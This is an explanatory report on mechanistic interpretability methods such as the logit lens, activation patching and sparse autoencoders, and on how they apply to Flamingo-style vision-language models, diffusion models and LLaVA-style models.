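# Mechanistic interpretability of Flamingo-style vision-language models and diffusion models

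## What does mechanistic interpretability assume about a model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers test an explanation by changing a value inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. The field exists because nobody writes down the procedure that a neural network follows. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good, and the resulting procedure exists only in those weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) likens the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and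 validating the description.

Much of the early work was on images. A team led largely by Chris Olah at OpenAI studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and traced a circuit of roughly 50,000 weights that detects curves. They understood it well enough to write replacement weights by hand, put them into the network and recover most of its performance. In *200 COP in MI* (200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability), Nanda (2023) says that work convinced him that reverse engineering a network was possible. He also observes that most of the field had since moved to language models. Most of the tools now in use were developed on language models.

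Mechanistic interpretability tools suit text models partly for reasons specific to text. They work less well on Flamingo-style models, which feed images into a language model through added layers, and on diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in steps. Understanding why requires knowing what the tools do and what they assume about a model.

### The transformer as a running sum

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in that vocabulary it outputs a score, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer begins by looking up a vector for each token of the input, the embedding. Every layer after that computes something from the vectors and adds its result to them. The running vector at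 each position is the residual stream, and Elhage and colleagues stress how simple it is. After layer L it is just a sum:

stream = embedding + attention outputs up to L + feed-forward outputs up to L

A last matrix, the unembedding, converts the final vector into logits.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query vector at the position that will receive information, and a key vector and a value vector at every position that might supply it. A softmax turns the dot products of the query with the keys into weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the receiving position. The query and key matrices determine where information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what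 gets copied, so a researcher can study the two separately. Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, process each position separately. They expand the vector at that position into a wide row of neurons, apply a nonlinear function and project the result back into the stream.

Because every layer adds to the same sum, multiplying the output matrix of an early layer by the input matrix of a much later one gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which measure how much the later layer reads of what the earlier one added. Many signals have to share the stream's dimensions. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a fifty-layer model, the layers below contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues developed this account on toy models with at most two layers, none of them feed-forward,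 and reported much less success with feed-forward layers. Researchers have nonetheless applied it to large models, and most of the toolkit presupposes it.

### Reading a vector, and changing it

The simplest tool is the probe. A researcher records a network's activations (the internal values it computes on a given input), labels the inputs by some property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. If a linear classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information in an accessible form. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu et al., 2025) identifies the need for labelled data and separate classifiers as the main drawback. A deeper problem is that a probe can pick up information that the network computes but never uses.

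The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding to the stream partway through the network, skipping the remaining layers, and reads off the highest-scoring words. On the prompt "The Colosseum is in", one might find vague place words in the middle layers and "Rome" in later ones. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed the method in a post that LessWrong's *Interpretability (ML & AI)* page dates to 31 August 2020. It works as often as it does because every layer adds its output to the same running sum that the unembedding eventually converts. Even the embedding contributes to the prediction. Elhage and colleagues point out that the path straight from embedding to unembedding captures which word tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". However, the model is trained only on its final output, so a middle-layer vector may not produce sensible words.

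Both methods only observe the model, whereas activation patching intervenes by copying an internal value from one run into another and checking whether the output changes accordingly. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". They have the same form and grammar, and both are completed by a location. Only the landmark differs, so any change a patch causes must relate to the landmark.

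Suppose that the Colosseum prompt is the clean one and the Louvre prompt the corrupted one. The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". With invented numbers, the experiment goes like this. The researcher runs the clean prompt, saves all the activations and finds a logit difference of 4. The corrupted prompt gives −1, since the model now prefers "Paris". Then comes a third run, on the corrupted prompt again, in which the researcher overwrites one activation, perhaps the output of a single feed-forward layer at the landmark's position, with its saved value from the clean run. The logit difference comes out at 3. The share of the effect that the patch recovers is

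(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 80%

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, uses this formula. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour, though *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that scores can fall outside that range.

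The 80% includes the contributions of earlier layers as well as the patched one, because the saved activation comes from a run in which they also saw the clean prompt. Several layers in a row can therefore each score 80%, so the score doesn't measure one layer's separate contribution. The logit difference can also rise because the patch damaged the model. If the corrupted run gave "Rome" a logit of 10 and "Paris" 11, a patched difference of 3 might mean that "Rome" rose to 14, or that "Paris" fell to 7 because the model became worse at naming any city. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits too. They still trust the logit difference more than any other measure, because components add to logits, while the effect on a probability depends on its starting point. Two extra units of logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty.

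The direction of copying also matters. Pasting clean values into a corrupted run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while pasting corrupted values into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. (Heimersheim and Nanda call these "denoising" and "noising", terms unrelated to the noise in diffusion models.) If an answer needs both part A and part B, restoring A alone doesn't bring it back, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone destroys it. If either part is enough, restoring A brings the answer back, and corrupting A alone has no effect. Researchers have found this second case in real models, where backup heads take over when the head that normally does the job is disabled. In one study, the backup heads made up for about 0.7 of the lost effect.

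Older experiments, and some recent ones, set an activation to zero. This can give the network values unlike any that occurred in training, so its output may be weak evidence about how it normally works. *reward-lens* (2026) lists this problem among the limits of patching in general. Using a value from a real run on a similar prompt disturbs the network less. Patching is still in common use. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which examines how language models recover from corrupted inputs, patches the corrupted and intact token positions separately at every layer and also blends the two runs in varying proportions.

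Attention knockout tests where information moves between positions. Before the softmax, the researcher sets the attention score between two chosen positions to minus infinity in every head of a layer. The attention weight becomes zero, so that layer can't carry information from one position to the other. If blocking the path from "Colosseum" to the last word makes the answer wrong in layers 15 to 20 but not in other layers, the information about the landmark probably crosses in those layers. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the information may have gone through an intermediate position.

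### From neurons to features

Patching a whole layer shows where a computation happens but not what it consists of. To find that out, researchers look for features, which are directions in a network's activity that stand for something recognisable. They don't use single neurons because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, as one would expect if many signals share few dimensions. A direction may involve thousands of neurons.

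The sparse autoencoder is the standard way to look for them. It is a small network, trained separately, that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each entry of z is either zero or a positive strength. The vector z is much longer than x; a stream of 4,000 dimensions might get a dictionary of 64,000 entries. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the reconstruction is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its strength in z, plus the constant b_dec. In the basic version, training minimises both the squared distance between x and its reconstruction and a penalty on the total size of z, which keeps most entries at zero. To find out what a feature stands for, the researcher looks for what the inputs that activate it most have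 in common, then raises or suppresses it in the running model to see whether the output changes accordingly.

In October 2023, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* reported that sparse autoencoders had extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The method's value has seemed less certain since then. A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs a model's activations exactly, and whatever it misses stays unexplained. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks on LessWrong and said it was giving such research lower priority.

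A sparse autoencoder describes the features present at one point in the network, but not how they produce the features at the next. A transcoder uses nearly the same equations, but it takes the input x of a feed-forward layer and learns to predict the layer's output, so it can replace the layer. Because layers only add to the residual stream, the direct effect of an earlier feature i on a later feature j is the strength of i times the dot product of i's output direction with j's input direction. This applies the virtual-weights idea to features instead of whole layers.

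An attribution graph combines these products for one input. It starts from an output, such as the logit for "Rome", and traces back to the features that contributed to it directly, then to the earlier features that contributed to those, and so on down to the input tokens. Researchers usually fix the attention weights at their values from that run, add nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, and prune the weak links. The graph describes the stand-in network, so researchers need to intervene on the original model to check that it works the same way. When the attention weights are fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why a head attended where it did.

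### Four conveniences of text

These tools are not defined in terms of language, but they all benefit from being used on text because of four properties of text models.

Text consists of discrete tokens that a researcher can swap. Replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" changes one fact and leaves the rest of the prompt alone, so the two runs line up position by position. When two inputs differ in length, however, the software behind *reward-lens* copies activations only along the stretch they share. Nanda, discussing a related method of testing circuits, warned that precisely controlled inputs are much harder to create for images. Changing a photograph of the Colosseum into one of the Louvre also changes the sky, the crowd and the angle of the light. One fallback is to corrupt the input with random noise, as early patching work on text also did. But Heimersheim and Nanda report that the outcome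 is very sensitive to the amount of noise. With slightly less than in the original experiments, the model recovers the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), who made that finding in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, treat such sensitivity to method as a general hazard of patching. One advantage of continuous inputs such as images is that they can change by tiny amounts. A researcher can therefore adjust an image gradually until it excites a given neuron as much as possible and then look at the result, a technique called feature visualisation.

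In a text transformer, all information passes through one residual stream. If a researcher replaces the stream at every position after layer 10, nothing from the first ten layers can reach the output by another route. Researchers can therefore search a model layer by layer without missing information that takes another path. Elhage and colleagues say that a purely additive stream is very unusual among network designs, and that even ResNets, the most similar design in wide use, apply nonlinear functions along theirs.

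One forward pass, in which the input goes through the layers once, produces one complete output. A chatbot writes a paragraph over many passes, each of which produces a full set of logits for the next token. Given the text so far, those logits are computed entirely within that pass, so an attribution graph for the token "Rome" has a clear beginning and end.

Finally, mechanistic interpretability assumes that internal vectors can be interpreted using a vocabulary. The logit lens depends on this directly, and the logit difference needs tokens such as "Rome" and "Paris" to compare.

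Patching works on Mamba, a language model without attention heads, but Mamba keeps the tokens, the additive stream, the single pass and the vocabulary, so it mostly shows that attention isn't essential. Reward models are a better test of whether one of these four properties can be missing, because they are language models altered to output one number, a rating of how good an answer is, instead of logits. *reward-lens* measures how far a patch moves that rating, and it gets its pairs of runs from the preferred and rejected answers already in the training data. Patching therefore seems not to need a vocabulary if another simple quantity can replace it. It is much less obvious what that quantity should be for a picture.

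### The two families

DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) adds image input to a pretrained language model without changing that model's weights. New cross-attention layers, inserted between the existing layers, take their queries from the text and their keys and values from the image. A learned multiplier, called the gate, controls how much each new layer adds to the stream. This report calls models with this design Flamingo-style models. The more common design, which Lin and colleagues focus on, connects an image encoder to the language model through a small bridge module. LLaVA, for example, turns the image into a series of vectors that sit beside the words in the prompt, so this report calls models of this type prompt-token models. Both types output text, so a Flamingo-style model still has a vocabulary at its output, although much of its input is no longer words.

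A diffusion model is trained to predict the random noise that has been added to images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each denoising step, usually guided by a text prompt. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, the best-known example, use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image and enlarges it again, while Stable Diffusion 3 uses a transformer. Producing an image takes many passes through the network, and the model has no output vocabulary that researchers can use to interpret the result.

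Researchers noticed early that diffusion models were unexplored. Nanda's list of problems on image models, which LessWrong dates to 8 January 2023, includes three about them. He asked whether feature visualisation would show any of their neurons to be clearly interpretable, whether they contain style neurons, which activate on a phrase such as "in the style of Thomas Kinkade", and whether different circuits are active at different noise levels. He rated the style and noise questions as feasible for a beginner with several weeks to spend, but warned that image models were outside his expertise and that the list might contain errors. His multimodal problems concerned CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits a picture, and the list does not mention Flamingo.

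In July 2024 Nanda marked the whole series as fairly out of date, giving the absence of sparse autoencoders as an example. Researchers would now frame his questions about interpretable neurons and style neurons in terms of features. His question about noise levels is less dated. It has no counterpart in an ordinary language model, which does not process the same output dozens of times at falling levels of noise.

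## How does a Flamingo-style model feed images into a language model, and what does that break?

DeepMind built Flamingo from two networks that it had trained separately: a vision encoder, which turns a picture into vectors, and Chinchilla, a language model trained only on text. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) kept the weights of both fixed and trained only the new parts that connect them. The model accepts text with images or short videos anywhere in it, and continues the text. Its main purpose was few-shot learning. For example, a user gives it a few captioned photographs, then a new photograph, and it writes its caption.

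Flamingo comes in versions with 3, 9 and 80 billion parameters. In the largest, Chinchilla accounts for 70 billion and the new layers for about 10 billion. We can illustrate what the new parts do with a photograph of a red car and the question "What colour is the car?"

### From a photograph to 64 vectors

The vision encoder is a convolutional network, which scans an image with small learned filters. DeepMind trained it on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption would produce similar vectors and mismatched pairs would not. Flamingo takes the encoder's last grid of feature vectors and flattens it into a list.

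The length of that list depends on the image's resolution and, for video, on the number of frames. The Perceiver Resampler turns a list of any length into exactly 64 vectors. It is a small six-layer transformer that starts from 64 learned vectors, which are the same for every image. In each layer, these vectors supply the queries, and the image features and the 64 vectors together supply the keys and values. By the last layer, each of the 64 can mix features from anywhere in the photograph, so there is no reason to expect one of them to correspond specifically to the car.

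The resampler also receives no explicit information about where in the grid a feature came from. Alayrac and colleagues tried adding this information and saw no improvement. They think a convolutional encoder probably already encodes some information about position in the features.

### Through the gate and into the stream

DeepMind inserted new layers in front of some of Chinchilla's blocks, each block being an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Let y be the residual stream at one position in the text, and let "image" be the 64 vectors. The new layers make two updates:

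y ← y + tanh(a) · CrossAttention(y, image)

y ← y + tanh(b) · FeedForward(y)

The feed-forward layer in the second line works on the y updated by the first line. Chinchilla's own block then processes the result as it always did. The gates are tanh(a) and tanh(b), where a and b are single trained numbers, separate for each inserted pair of layers. Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and tanh(0) is 0.

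Both numbers start at zero, so at the beginning of training the new layers add nothing and Flamingo gives the same output as Chinchilla. Training then opens the gates gradually.

Suppose one cross-attention head picks up the car's colour at the last position of the prompt, where the model must produce "red". Without a gate, the head's output would add 2.0 to the logit of "red". If a = 0.5, the gate is tanh(0.5) = 0.46, and the head adds 0.46 × 2.0 = 0.92. This is only the direct effect, since later layers may also use the head's output and raise or lower the logit further.

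The gate has the same value for every word and every image, so if an image affects "red" more than "the", that difference has to come from the output that the gate multiplies.

The smallest Flamingo has new layers before each of its 24 blocks, while the largest has them before every seventh of its 80 blocks, so the image enters at 12 places. Alayrac and colleagues tested these choices by retraining Flamingo-3B on a shortened schedule, changing one thing at a time. Their overall score is the average, across five captioning and question-answering benchmarks, of the model's result as a percentage of the best published result.

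| Version of Flamingo-3B | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Full design | 70.7 |
| No tanh gates | 66.5 |
| New layers before every second block | 68.2 |
| New layers before every fourth block | 68.8 |
| New layers at one point only, in the middle | 59.8 |
| Resampler replaced by a plain feed-forward network | 66.6 |
| Every word can attend to all earlier images | 63.5 |
| Pretrained language model unfrozen | 62.7 |
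| Language model trained from random weights | 57.8 |

Removing the gates lowered the score by 4.2 points, and training became unstable. Unfreezing the pretrained language model lowered the score by 8.0 points, which Alayrac and colleagues attribute to the model forgetting what it had learned from text. Individual benchmark results fit that explanation. Accuracy on OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, fell from 42.1 to 33.7, while the video captioning score rose slightly, from 53.4 to 53.9.

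The small gaps in the table are less reliable because DeepMind did not repeat the runs to measure how much scores vary by chance. The version with new layers before every second block did slightly worse than the one with half as many, but a difference of half a point is probably due to chance. Gating and freezing have much larger effects. DeepMind chose them to improve performance, but they also make the model easier to study.

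### Three images in one prompt

Suppose a prompt contains photographs of a cat, a dog and a horse, each followed by a caption like "This is my cat". The model turns each photograph into 64 vectors. When it processes the word "horse" in the last caption, a mask blocks cross-attention to the cat and dog vectors, leaving only the 64 from the latest photograph.

The cat photograph can still affect what the model writes at the end. The words "This is my cat" attended to the cat's vectors, so the stream at those positions may contain the cat's colour, and the language model's ordinary attention can carry information from those positions to later words. If the prompt ends with "What colour was the cat?", any information from the photograph has to arrive this way.

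The table shows that giving words direct access to all earlier images made the model worse. Alayrac and colleagues suggest this is because the vectors don't identify which image they came from. Restricting this access also lets Flamingo handle more images than it was trained on. Training used at most five images from each web page, but the model still benefited from prompts with 32.

Some evidence suggests that information from earlier images still reaches later words. In *CASA*, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) built a cross-attention model for video in which words can attend only to the latest frame, although a marker after each frame stays in the text. On average, it scored 3.9 percent below the original model, which can attend to every frame. Böhle and colleagues conclude that the marker positions hold a compressed record of past frames. That seems plausible, but the last frame alone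 is enough to answer some questions about a video. Patching the residual stream at the markers would test this more directly.

### What the design does to the tools

The logit lens needs a vector from the residual stream, and Flamingo's image vectors never enter it. They are also the wrong length for the unembedding matrix, since the resampler's vectors have 1,536 numbers and the largest model's residual stream has 8,192. The lens can still be applied to the stream just before and just after a cross-attention layer. If the score for "red" rises sharply between the two, that layer probably added something about the colour.

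A researcher can also translate a single image vector by multiplying it by one head's value and output matrices, which gives what the head would write if it attended only to that vector, and then applying the unembedding. But the largest Flamingo has 12 cross-attention layers of 64 heads each, so every image vector has 768 such translations, which need not agree. Attribution graphs have a related problem, because some branches end at one of 64 unlabeled image vectors rather than at a word of the prompt, as they would in a text model.

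The resampler makes it hard to trace its 64 output vectors back to the picture. Replacing one vector with its counterpart from another photograph isn't equivalent to changing one region of the image. To find out whether the model used the car's door or the road behind it, a researcher has to change the pixels or the encoder's grid and run the resampler again.

Compression can also remove information before it reaches the language model. Böhle and colleagues measured how a similar compressor, the Q-Former, affects scores in a model that places image vectors in the prompt. The average score on detailed charts and documents fell from 74.2 with all 1,156 vectors to 62.7 with 128 and 56.0 with 32, while the score on general questions about images fell only 3.7 points over the same range. These figures don't carry over directly to Flamingo, but they suggest checking the resampler when a model that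 has one misreads a chart. If compression removed the number on the chart, experiments inside the language model won't find the fault. Comparing a probe trained on the encoder's grid with one trained on the resampler's 64 vectors would show whether the number was lost.

Having a fixed number of vectors also makes patching easier. Every photograph produces 64, so two runs with the same question and different images line up exactly. The image vectors don't depend on the question and stay the same across all cross-attention layers, because information flows only from image to text. A researcher could therefore give different layers different images, such as a red car for the first six cross-attention layers and a blue one for the last six, then move the boundary and see when the answer changes. This experiment has no equally simple version in a prompt-token model, because the image vectors change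 as they pass through the language model's layers. However, Flamingo wasn't trained on such mixtures, so strange outputs would be hard to interpret.

Layer-by-layer patching relies on information reaching the later layers only through the residual stream, but Flamingo's later layers also receive image information through cross-attention. Suppose a researcher runs the largest model on the blue car and, after block 10, replaces the stream at every position with values from the red-car run. Ten of the twelve cross-attention layers come after this point, and each supplies information about the blue car. A mixed result therefore wouldn't show that the first ten blocks had failed to record the colour. For the patch to fully determine the output, as it would in a text-only model, the researcher also has to replace the image vectors for the remaining layers.

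The colour of a car can reach the answer by two routes. Cross-attention can carry it from the image directly to the last position of the prompt, or to the word "car", from which the language model's self-attention passes it on. Either route may be enough by itself, so attention knockout has to block them separately and then together. This is easier to study for earlier images, because the mask already blocks the direct route.

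The size of a gate is a poor measure of how much its layer uses the image, because the layer's contribution also depends on the values the gate multiplies. Alayrac and colleagues plotted the gates over the course of training for Flamingo-3B, but warned that the size of those values may also vary with depth. If a layer's output would add 10 to the answer's logit before gating, a gate of 0.2 lets it add 2.0, more than twice as much as the head in the earlier example, which had a gate of 0.46. More fundamentally, gate size is partly arbitrary, since doubling a cross-attention layer's output matrix and halving its gate leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. A better test is to switch layers off and measure how much worse the model performs. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) applies this test to Llama 3.2 Vision, a later model of this type.

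Attention weights are misleading for a different reason. In a prompt-token model, words and image vectors share one softmax, so a word can put nearly all its weight on other words. In a Flamingo-style cross-attention layer, the softmax covers only image vectors, so the weights over them sum to one even for a word such as "the". A map of those weights shows where a head took its information from, but not whether that information affected the model's output. To judge that, a researcher has to look at the size of the head's output after the gate.

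Images may have little effect on how the model predicts most words. Gao, Awadalla and colleagues (2023) built *OpenFlamingo*, an open reproduction of Flamingo, and noticed that its predictions on web pages improved very slowly after an early gain. They suspect that most words on such pages can be predicted without the images. Averages over ordinary web text could therefore make the cross-attention layers look almost useless, so experiments need questions whose answers depend on the image.

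### Closing every gate

Setting all the gates to zero in a trained Flamingo should give back Chinchilla, because both updates then leave y unchanged and only the frozen layers still have an effect. Alayrac and colleagues make this claim only about the start of training. We can fairly safely infer that it also holds at the end, because training never changed the language model's weights.

The model with its gates closed gives researchers an unusually clean baseline. Suppose a photograph shows a green banana and the model outputs "yellow". Alayrac and colleagues report similar mistakes, where the answer is likely given the text but wrong given the image. If "yellow" has the same logit with the gates closed, the language model's predictions from the text are enough to explain the error. If its logit is much higher with the gates open, the new layers contributed to the mistake, and the encoder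 or the resampler may have misrepresented the picture.

Even without a photograph, the new feed-forward layers still change the residual stream at every word, so leaving the photograph out isn't equivalent to closing every gate. These layers may have learned patterns that don't depend on any particular image, such as the style of a caption. Closing only the cross-attention gates removes the image's influence but keeps those patterns. Comparing that run with one in which every gate is closed would show how much the new feed-forward layers contribute on their own.

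Because the language model's weights are frozen, a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model might also be usable on the Flamingo version without retraining. It might work poorly wherever cross-attention pushes the residual stream towards values that text alone never produces, but a higher reconstruction error would give some warning of that.

The baseline has exceptions because Flamingo's prompts contain special markers that Chinchilla never learned, including a newly trained one for the end of the text that goes with an image. These markers can affect accuracy considerably. Gao and colleagues trained two small models that differed in whether the vectors for their two markers were trainable or stayed at random values. Without any worked examples that included images, the model with trainable vectors answered 17.6% of questions about photographs correctly, and the other answered 5.5%.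 A marker is the same for every picture, so it can't describe the image, but it may well indicate what sort of text comes next. An exact comparison with the original language model has to leave the markers out.

A researcher also has to close the gates at every position in the text. If the model has already written "a red car" with the gates open, those words remain in the prompt and reveal the answer. Keys and values cached from that run can reveal it too. If the researcher closes only some of the gates, the remaining cross-attention layers receive inputs unlike those in training, which may cause part of any damage.

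Finally, the argument fails if the developers changed the language model. Böhle and colleagues trained the text model Helium together with its new cross-attention layers, so removing those layers would not restore the original Helium. In some versions they also replaced every second self-attention layer with a cross-attention layer, and switching those off would leave gaps in the network. When they added cross-attention to Qwen2.5-VL, they kept its language model frozen, so removing the new layers would restore it. But that model had already been trained on images, so it isn't a text-only baseline.

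### OpenFlamingo, IDEFICS and Llama 3.2 Vision

DeepMind never released Flamingo's weights, so other researchers have to run these experiments on models based on it. Gao and colleagues published five OpenFlamingo models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They kept the resampler, the frozen language model and the rule that a word attends only to the most recent image. They used CLIP's vision encoder, open language models and public training data in place of DeepMind's own, and left out video. Depending on the model, the new layers come before every block, every second block or every fourth block.

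OpenFlamingo averages between 80 and 89 percent of the performance of the corresponding Flamingo models. On questions about photographs, the 9-billion-parameter version scores 52.7% when the prompt contains no example images, close to its Flamingo counterpart's 51.8%. With 32 examples, OpenFlamingo scores 53.3% and Flamingo 60.4%. Gao and colleagues suspect that this gap comes from their training data, in which most sequences contained few images. OpenFlamingo is therefore a reasonable stand-in for studying how one image affects an answer, but a weaker one for studying how Flamingo learns from a series of examples.

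Laurençon and colleagues at Hugging Face released IDEFICS in 2023, in versions with 9 and 80 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues describe it as Flamingo-style and say it differs from OpenFlamingo in using a language model from Meta's LLaMA family and training on OBELISC, a collection of web pages. Researchers can use the larger version to examine the design at the scale of DeepMind's biggest model.

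Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision (2024), which has versions with 11 and 90 billion parameters, departs further from the original Flamingo. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes how the model joins features from several layers of the vision encoder, converts them to the width of the language model and feeds them to evenly spaced cross-attention layers. It doesn't reduce each image to 64 vectors, as Flamingo does. In *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) count 1,601 vectors for a small image and 6,404 for a large one.

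The larger number of vectors removes one of the difficulties with Flamingo, because most of them now correspond to patches of the image. When Lee and colleagues discarded the vectors that received the least attention, they could mark the discarded patches on the photograph and see that the patches showing text and everyday objects had mostly been kept. The correspondence is only approximate. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, explains that encoders that divide an image into patches use attention to combine information across them, so a patch's final vector also reflects the rest of the image. The change also makes activation patching harder, because the number of vectors varies with the size of the image, and a researcher has to choose images of matching size so that the vectors from two runs correspond.

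The closed-gate baseline applies to Llama 3.2 Vision only if its language model has the same weights as the text model used for comparison. Anyone who relies on the baseline should compare the weights first, which is easy when both models' weights are public.

Flamingo's design is now uncommon. Böhle and colleagues, writing in December 2025, call cross-attention models "scarce" and say that inserting image vectors into the prompt has become the dominant approach. They don't give a count, and their judgement can only cover models whose designs are public. The recent examples they discuss, such as mPLUG-Owl3 and StreamChat, are mostly for long series of images or live video. Cross-attention suits these uses because images don't take up room in the text sequence, so memory use grows much more slowly.

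Their experiments suggest that cross-attention's poor reputation is partly due to older training methods. When they trained both designs on Helium in the same way, the cross-attention model scored only 1.5 percent lower on average, but was clearly behind on charts and infographics. Its most efficient variants processed over six times as many video frames per second.

Some newer designs fall between the two families. *ViCA* (2026) starts from a prompt-token model and finds that using attention to update image vectors contributes much less to performance than using it to carry information from image to text. It removes the updates and retrains the model without a significant loss of performance. Attention then moves information only from image to text, as in Flamingo, so methods that depend on this one-way flow may be useful beyond Flamingo's direct descendants.

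## What has been learned from models that place images in the prompt?

Most of what researchers know about how a language model uses a picture comes from prompt-token models, which put image vectors in the prompt beside the words. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) attribute this focus to the fact that these models usually perform better than cross-attention models. Prompt-token models are also much more convenient to study.

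LLaVA-1.5, the model used in most of the early studies, cuts an image into 576 patches. CLIP's vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, and a small network converts that vector to the width of the language model's residual stream. The 576 vectors then go before the words of the question. Each patch therefore has its own position and residual stream, just as a word does. Researchers can run the logit lens, patching and attention knockout on image positions with almost the same code they use for text.

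The converted image vectors don't match the embedding of any word, so decoding them into words at the input gives nothing meaningful. Researchers had to run experiments to find out what the vectors contain.

### Finding an object among 576 vectors

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) investigated where LLaVA-1.5 stores information about a given object. This wasn't obvious because vision encoders mix information across patches, and some collect information about the whole picture in a few background vectors of unusually large magnitude, called registers. Neo and colleagues replaced selected image vectors with an average vector computed from 50,000 photographs, then counted how often the model failed to identify an object it had previously identified correctly.

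They used simple photographs, each with a single small object of the target kind. Because a tennis court can suggest a racket by itself, they also hid the object under noise and discarded any image in which the model still named it. This left 4,318 images. In three tests, the model had to describe the image, say whether the object was in it, or answer one of 100 handwritten questions such as "What is on the bed?"

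| Vectors replaced in LLaVA-1.5 | Average number | Failures, descriptions | Failures, yes/no | Failures, handwritten questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own patches | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| The object and a one-patch border | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Those a gradient method ranked highest | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random vectors | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Registers | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

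LLaVA-1.5 seems to store most of the information about a small object near the object's place in the picture, including some in neighbouring vectors. Neo and colleagues report that object identification accuracy drops by over 70% under ablation, but that figure comes from ablating both the object's own patches and those bordering it. Ablating only the object's own patches gives a drop of 33%.

The LLaVA results for descriptions and yes/no questions may also come from only 39 images, not 4,318, because every percentage in those two tests except the random baseline is a multiple of 1/39. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, showed the same pattern with larger drops, so the finding doesn't depend on that sample alone.

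### Reading image positions as words

Neo and colleagues next applied the logit lens to the image positions. In the later layers, positions on a sweater decoded to "swe", and others to "diam" and "cross", which fit the sweater's diamond pattern. There was little reason to expect this, because LLaVA is not trained to predict words at image positions.

To measure this, they took 170 photographs of large objects and used the layer where the lens did best for each one. On average, the lens's top word was the object's name at 23.7% of the object's positions, compared with 6.5% in a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B. Choosing the best layer for each image raises these figures, while requiring the exact name lowers them, since "diam" counts as a miss. The results show that the lens sometimes works on images, but not that a researcher can rely on it at any particular position.

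A word decoded from an image position may also have no effect on the answer. In a photograph of apples, some background positions decoded to numbers, possibly a count. When Neo and colleagues replaced the vectors at those positions, the description stayed the same and the numbers still appeared in the lens. They suspect that the language model's own processing produces such words.

### How the picture reaches the answer

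To test how the object's information reaches the last position, where the model produces its answer, Neo and colleagues blocked attention from the object and its border to that position. Blocking it in layers 15 to 24 left 82% of the correct answers intact, and blocking it in every layer left 67%. Since most correct answers survived without the direct path, the information must also travel through other positions.

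Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found such a route in four LLaVA models. They asked the models about 920 questions of each of six types, including questions such as "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?" They separately blocked attention from the whole image to the question, from the relevant objects to the question, and from the image or the question to the last position.

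The models transfer general information about the image to the question words in the lower layers, then information about the objects the question concerns in the middle layers. In the higher layers, they transfer the combined result from the question words to the last position. Zhang and colleagues analysed only questions that the models answered correctly, so these findings may not explain errors.

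Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, studied a much larger model, InternVL2-76B, with the prompt "describe the image" and 80 photographs. They stopped the words of the description from attending to the image, so the model could get visual information only through the short prompt. It still named the prominent objects. A language model compared the objects in the new description with those in the original to compute an F1 score, which falls when objects are missing or invented.

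F1 was 0.4 in this experiment. Even nearly harmless interventions scored only about 0.8, so the prompt's words carried roughly half of what the method can detect, though the comparison is imprecise. When Kaduri and colleagues instead cut the prompt off from the image and let the description attend to the image freely, F1 fell to zero. They conclude that the summary in the prompt is essential. However, the model no longer produced meaningful responses, so the intervention may have damaged it more generally.

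### Crediting individual heads

These experiments blocked all the heads of a layer together. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) investigated which heads carry the image information. They tested ten prompt-token models on the question "What is the main object in the image?", using 200 photographs that the models had identified correctly.

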